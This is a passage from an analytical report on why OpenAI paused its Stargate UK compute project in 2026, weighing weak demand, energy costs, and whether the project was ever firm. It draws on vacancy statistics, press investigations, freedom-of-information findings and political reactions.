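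Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it expected, but there is evidence about the British market as a whole. According to Koopman, a study published by Science Works on 29 October 2026 found that developers had started construction on only 13 percent of Britain's planned data center capacity, and that more than two-fifths of the planned capacity had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the study, said it showed "that demand for UK compute might be low too", in addition to the known problems with planning and the grid.

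The 13 percent figure seems believable, and may even be too high. CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build out* puts the capacity under construction at the end of 2025 at 0.87 GW, about 7 percent of the combined total when added to the 10.88 GW that developers had announced or had permission for. The two studies probably count the pipeline differently, and some projects will have started construction between the two studies.

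Neither finding proves that demand is weak. A developer may have a tenant but be waiting for a grid connection, or the tenant may want to keep its plans secret. Much of the pipeline is also speculative, so the developer of a project without a tenant may never have seriously looked for one.

Property firms mostly describe the opposite problem, a shortage of capacity. The vacant share of British data center capacity fell from 27 percent in 2016 to 8 percent at the start of 2026, according to figures from the estate agent Savills in Compare the Cloud's *UK Data Centre Vacancy Hits 8%* (2026). Customers took a record 217 MW in 2025. ITPro's *The UK is running on fumes* uses the same research to argue that developers cannot build fast enough. In *'Everything else will go where it is easier to build'*, Hale (2026) reported in October that experts thought Britain was falling behind Europe while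 demand kept rising sharply.

The figures for early 2026 fit the supply-shortage explanation less well. In the first quarter, developers completed 48 MW but customers took only 19 MW. If a shortage of supply were the only thing holding the market back, customers should have taken most of the new space. This could be chance, because one quarter is short and leases tend to come in large blocks. But it was also the quarter in which OpenAI was meant to be exploring its first deployment of chips in Britain. The 17 MW those chips needed would almost have doubled the capacity taken nationally.

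Newcastle is also far from most of the demand. London had 1,637 MW of Britain's 1,803 MW of live capacity in the Savills figures, or 91 percent, and ITPro describes the cloud market elsewhere as "fairly shallow". The vacancy rate was 7 percent in London and 8 percent nationally, which implies that about 18 percent of the capacity outside London was vacant. Because the published figures are rounded, that share could be as low as 7 percent or as high as 28 percent.

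Alexander mapped the sector and found that much of Britain's existing capacity is unused, which seems to contradict an 8 percent vacancy rate. Both may be right if tenants have rented more power than they draw, since agents count rented space as occupied even when its computers are idle.

Strong demand from cloud companies in London would not show that banks and hospitals wanted OpenAI's models to run in Britain. The government accepted in November 2025 that other countries "can and will" handle some AI work for British users. Weak demand for sovereign computing is a plausible reason for the pause. The evidence for both this explanation and the energy one is circumstantial, but OpenAI cited energy costs and never mentioned demand.

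### Was there a project to pause?

It is also possible that OpenAI needed no special reason to pause Stargate UK because the project had never properly started. OpenAI had promised only to explore renting the chips.

The Guardian did most of the reporting on this. In March 2026 its reporter Aisha Down visited Nscale's site at Loughton, part of a separate project for Microsoft, and found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Nscale had said it had bought the site, but land records still listed another company as the owner. A government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale, but the newspaper found that nobody had signed it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

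In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site for Stargate UK before announcing the project. OpenAI replied by repeating its April statement.

These findings support only limited conclusions. Loughton was not part of Stargate UK, and Nscale had planning permission there by July, so an empty yard in March did not mean that the company had no intention of building. OpenAI planned to rent chips from a company whose job was to find and inspect buildings, so it could reasonably have left a site visit until it was ready to sign. British freedom-of-information law covers public bodies, not private companies, so official records may omit a visit that OpenAI's staff made without telling the council or the government.

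Still, a company close to renting 8,000 chips would normally want to see where they were going. The lack of a visit is good evidence that OpenAI had not got far by September 2025, but we can infer little from it about whether OpenAI intended to go further or why it stopped.

*Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes a freedom-of-information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption about the £20 billion that the North East AI Growth Zone was supposed to attract. The department replied that the figure was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. It had calculated the cost of filling the site with data centers based on the power available, and no investor had promised the money. The department also acknowledged to another campaign group that its forecast of 5,000 jobs in the zone came from the developer.

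EuropeanPowell, who writes a newsletter critical of the zones and advised on the Spotlight report, adds that ten large data centers in the region had received planning permission in March 2025, six months before the government created the zone, and that no more were planned. If so, the zone relabeled data centers that developers had already planned, and its creation is not evidence that anyone was preparing another for Stargate UK.

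The £20 billion was never a budget for Stargate UK. At the prices used earlier, the building and equipment for the first 8,000 chips would cost about £660 million, or 3 percent of that sum, and all 31,000 would cost about £2.6 billion. TechRadar overstated the project's value even more in a headline that put it at £31 billion, the total for a package of investments by many technology companies. The department's reply therefore discredits the government's figure, but OpenAI had not given a figure of its own.

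Spotlight on Corruption calculates that businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84 percent of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centers between July 2024 and June 2026. Nvidia and Nscale both had meetings, but the government has released the minutes only in redacted form. If the full minutes show that either company warned about electricity prices before September 2025, they would be much better evidence for the energy explanation than a press statement.

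The theory that the project was never firm explains why OpenAI could leave so easily, but so far it does not explain why OpenAI chose to. Companies sign many firm contracts after a period of exploration. Energy costs may have been one of the things OpenAI learned about while exploring the project, although it would not have needed six months to learn that British electricity was expensive.

### How politicians used the explanation

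The opposition accepted OpenAI's reasons immediately. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, said that when global firms cite high energy costs and uncertain regulation as reasons to leave, "it tells you everything about the direction of travel". He also accused Labour of courting headlines from big technology companies while neglecting British start-ups. These criticisms are in some tension, because if Stargate UK was mostly publicity, its loss is weaker evidence about British energy prices.

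Ministers had to defend both their energy policy and the announcement. The department first said that it was working to create "the right conditions for investment", a phrase very close to OpenAI's own, and that it was still working with the company. It neither accepted nor denied that energy was the problem. By the end of April, ministers were denying that energy pricing had changed and blaming a worldwide "recalibration" of Stargate for the pause.

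The government's later explanation fits the decisions in Norway and Texas well, but it also suited ministers because it attributed the pause to OpenAI rather than to British policy. The opposition had reason to prefer the energy explanation, which put the blame on the government. Neither side produced a document from OpenAI to support its version.

### The project in December 2026

By early December 2026, OpenAI had announced neither a restart nor a cancellation of Stargate UK. Its last public position was that it was exploring the project.

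The North East Combined Authority's *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026) promoted the zone to investors in May, with sections on land, skills and AI adoption. Narayan had said in April that Cobalt Park was talking to other possible customers, but none had been announced by December.

Nscale was in a weaker position than when OpenAI paused. It had also lost Microsoft at Loughton, and *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) warned that this might endanger its plans to list its shares. Nscale badly needed a British tenant, so it might accept a lower rent if OpenAI wanted to return. A cut of £20 million a year would offset the whole difference in electricity costs between Britain and America for the first 8,000 chips.
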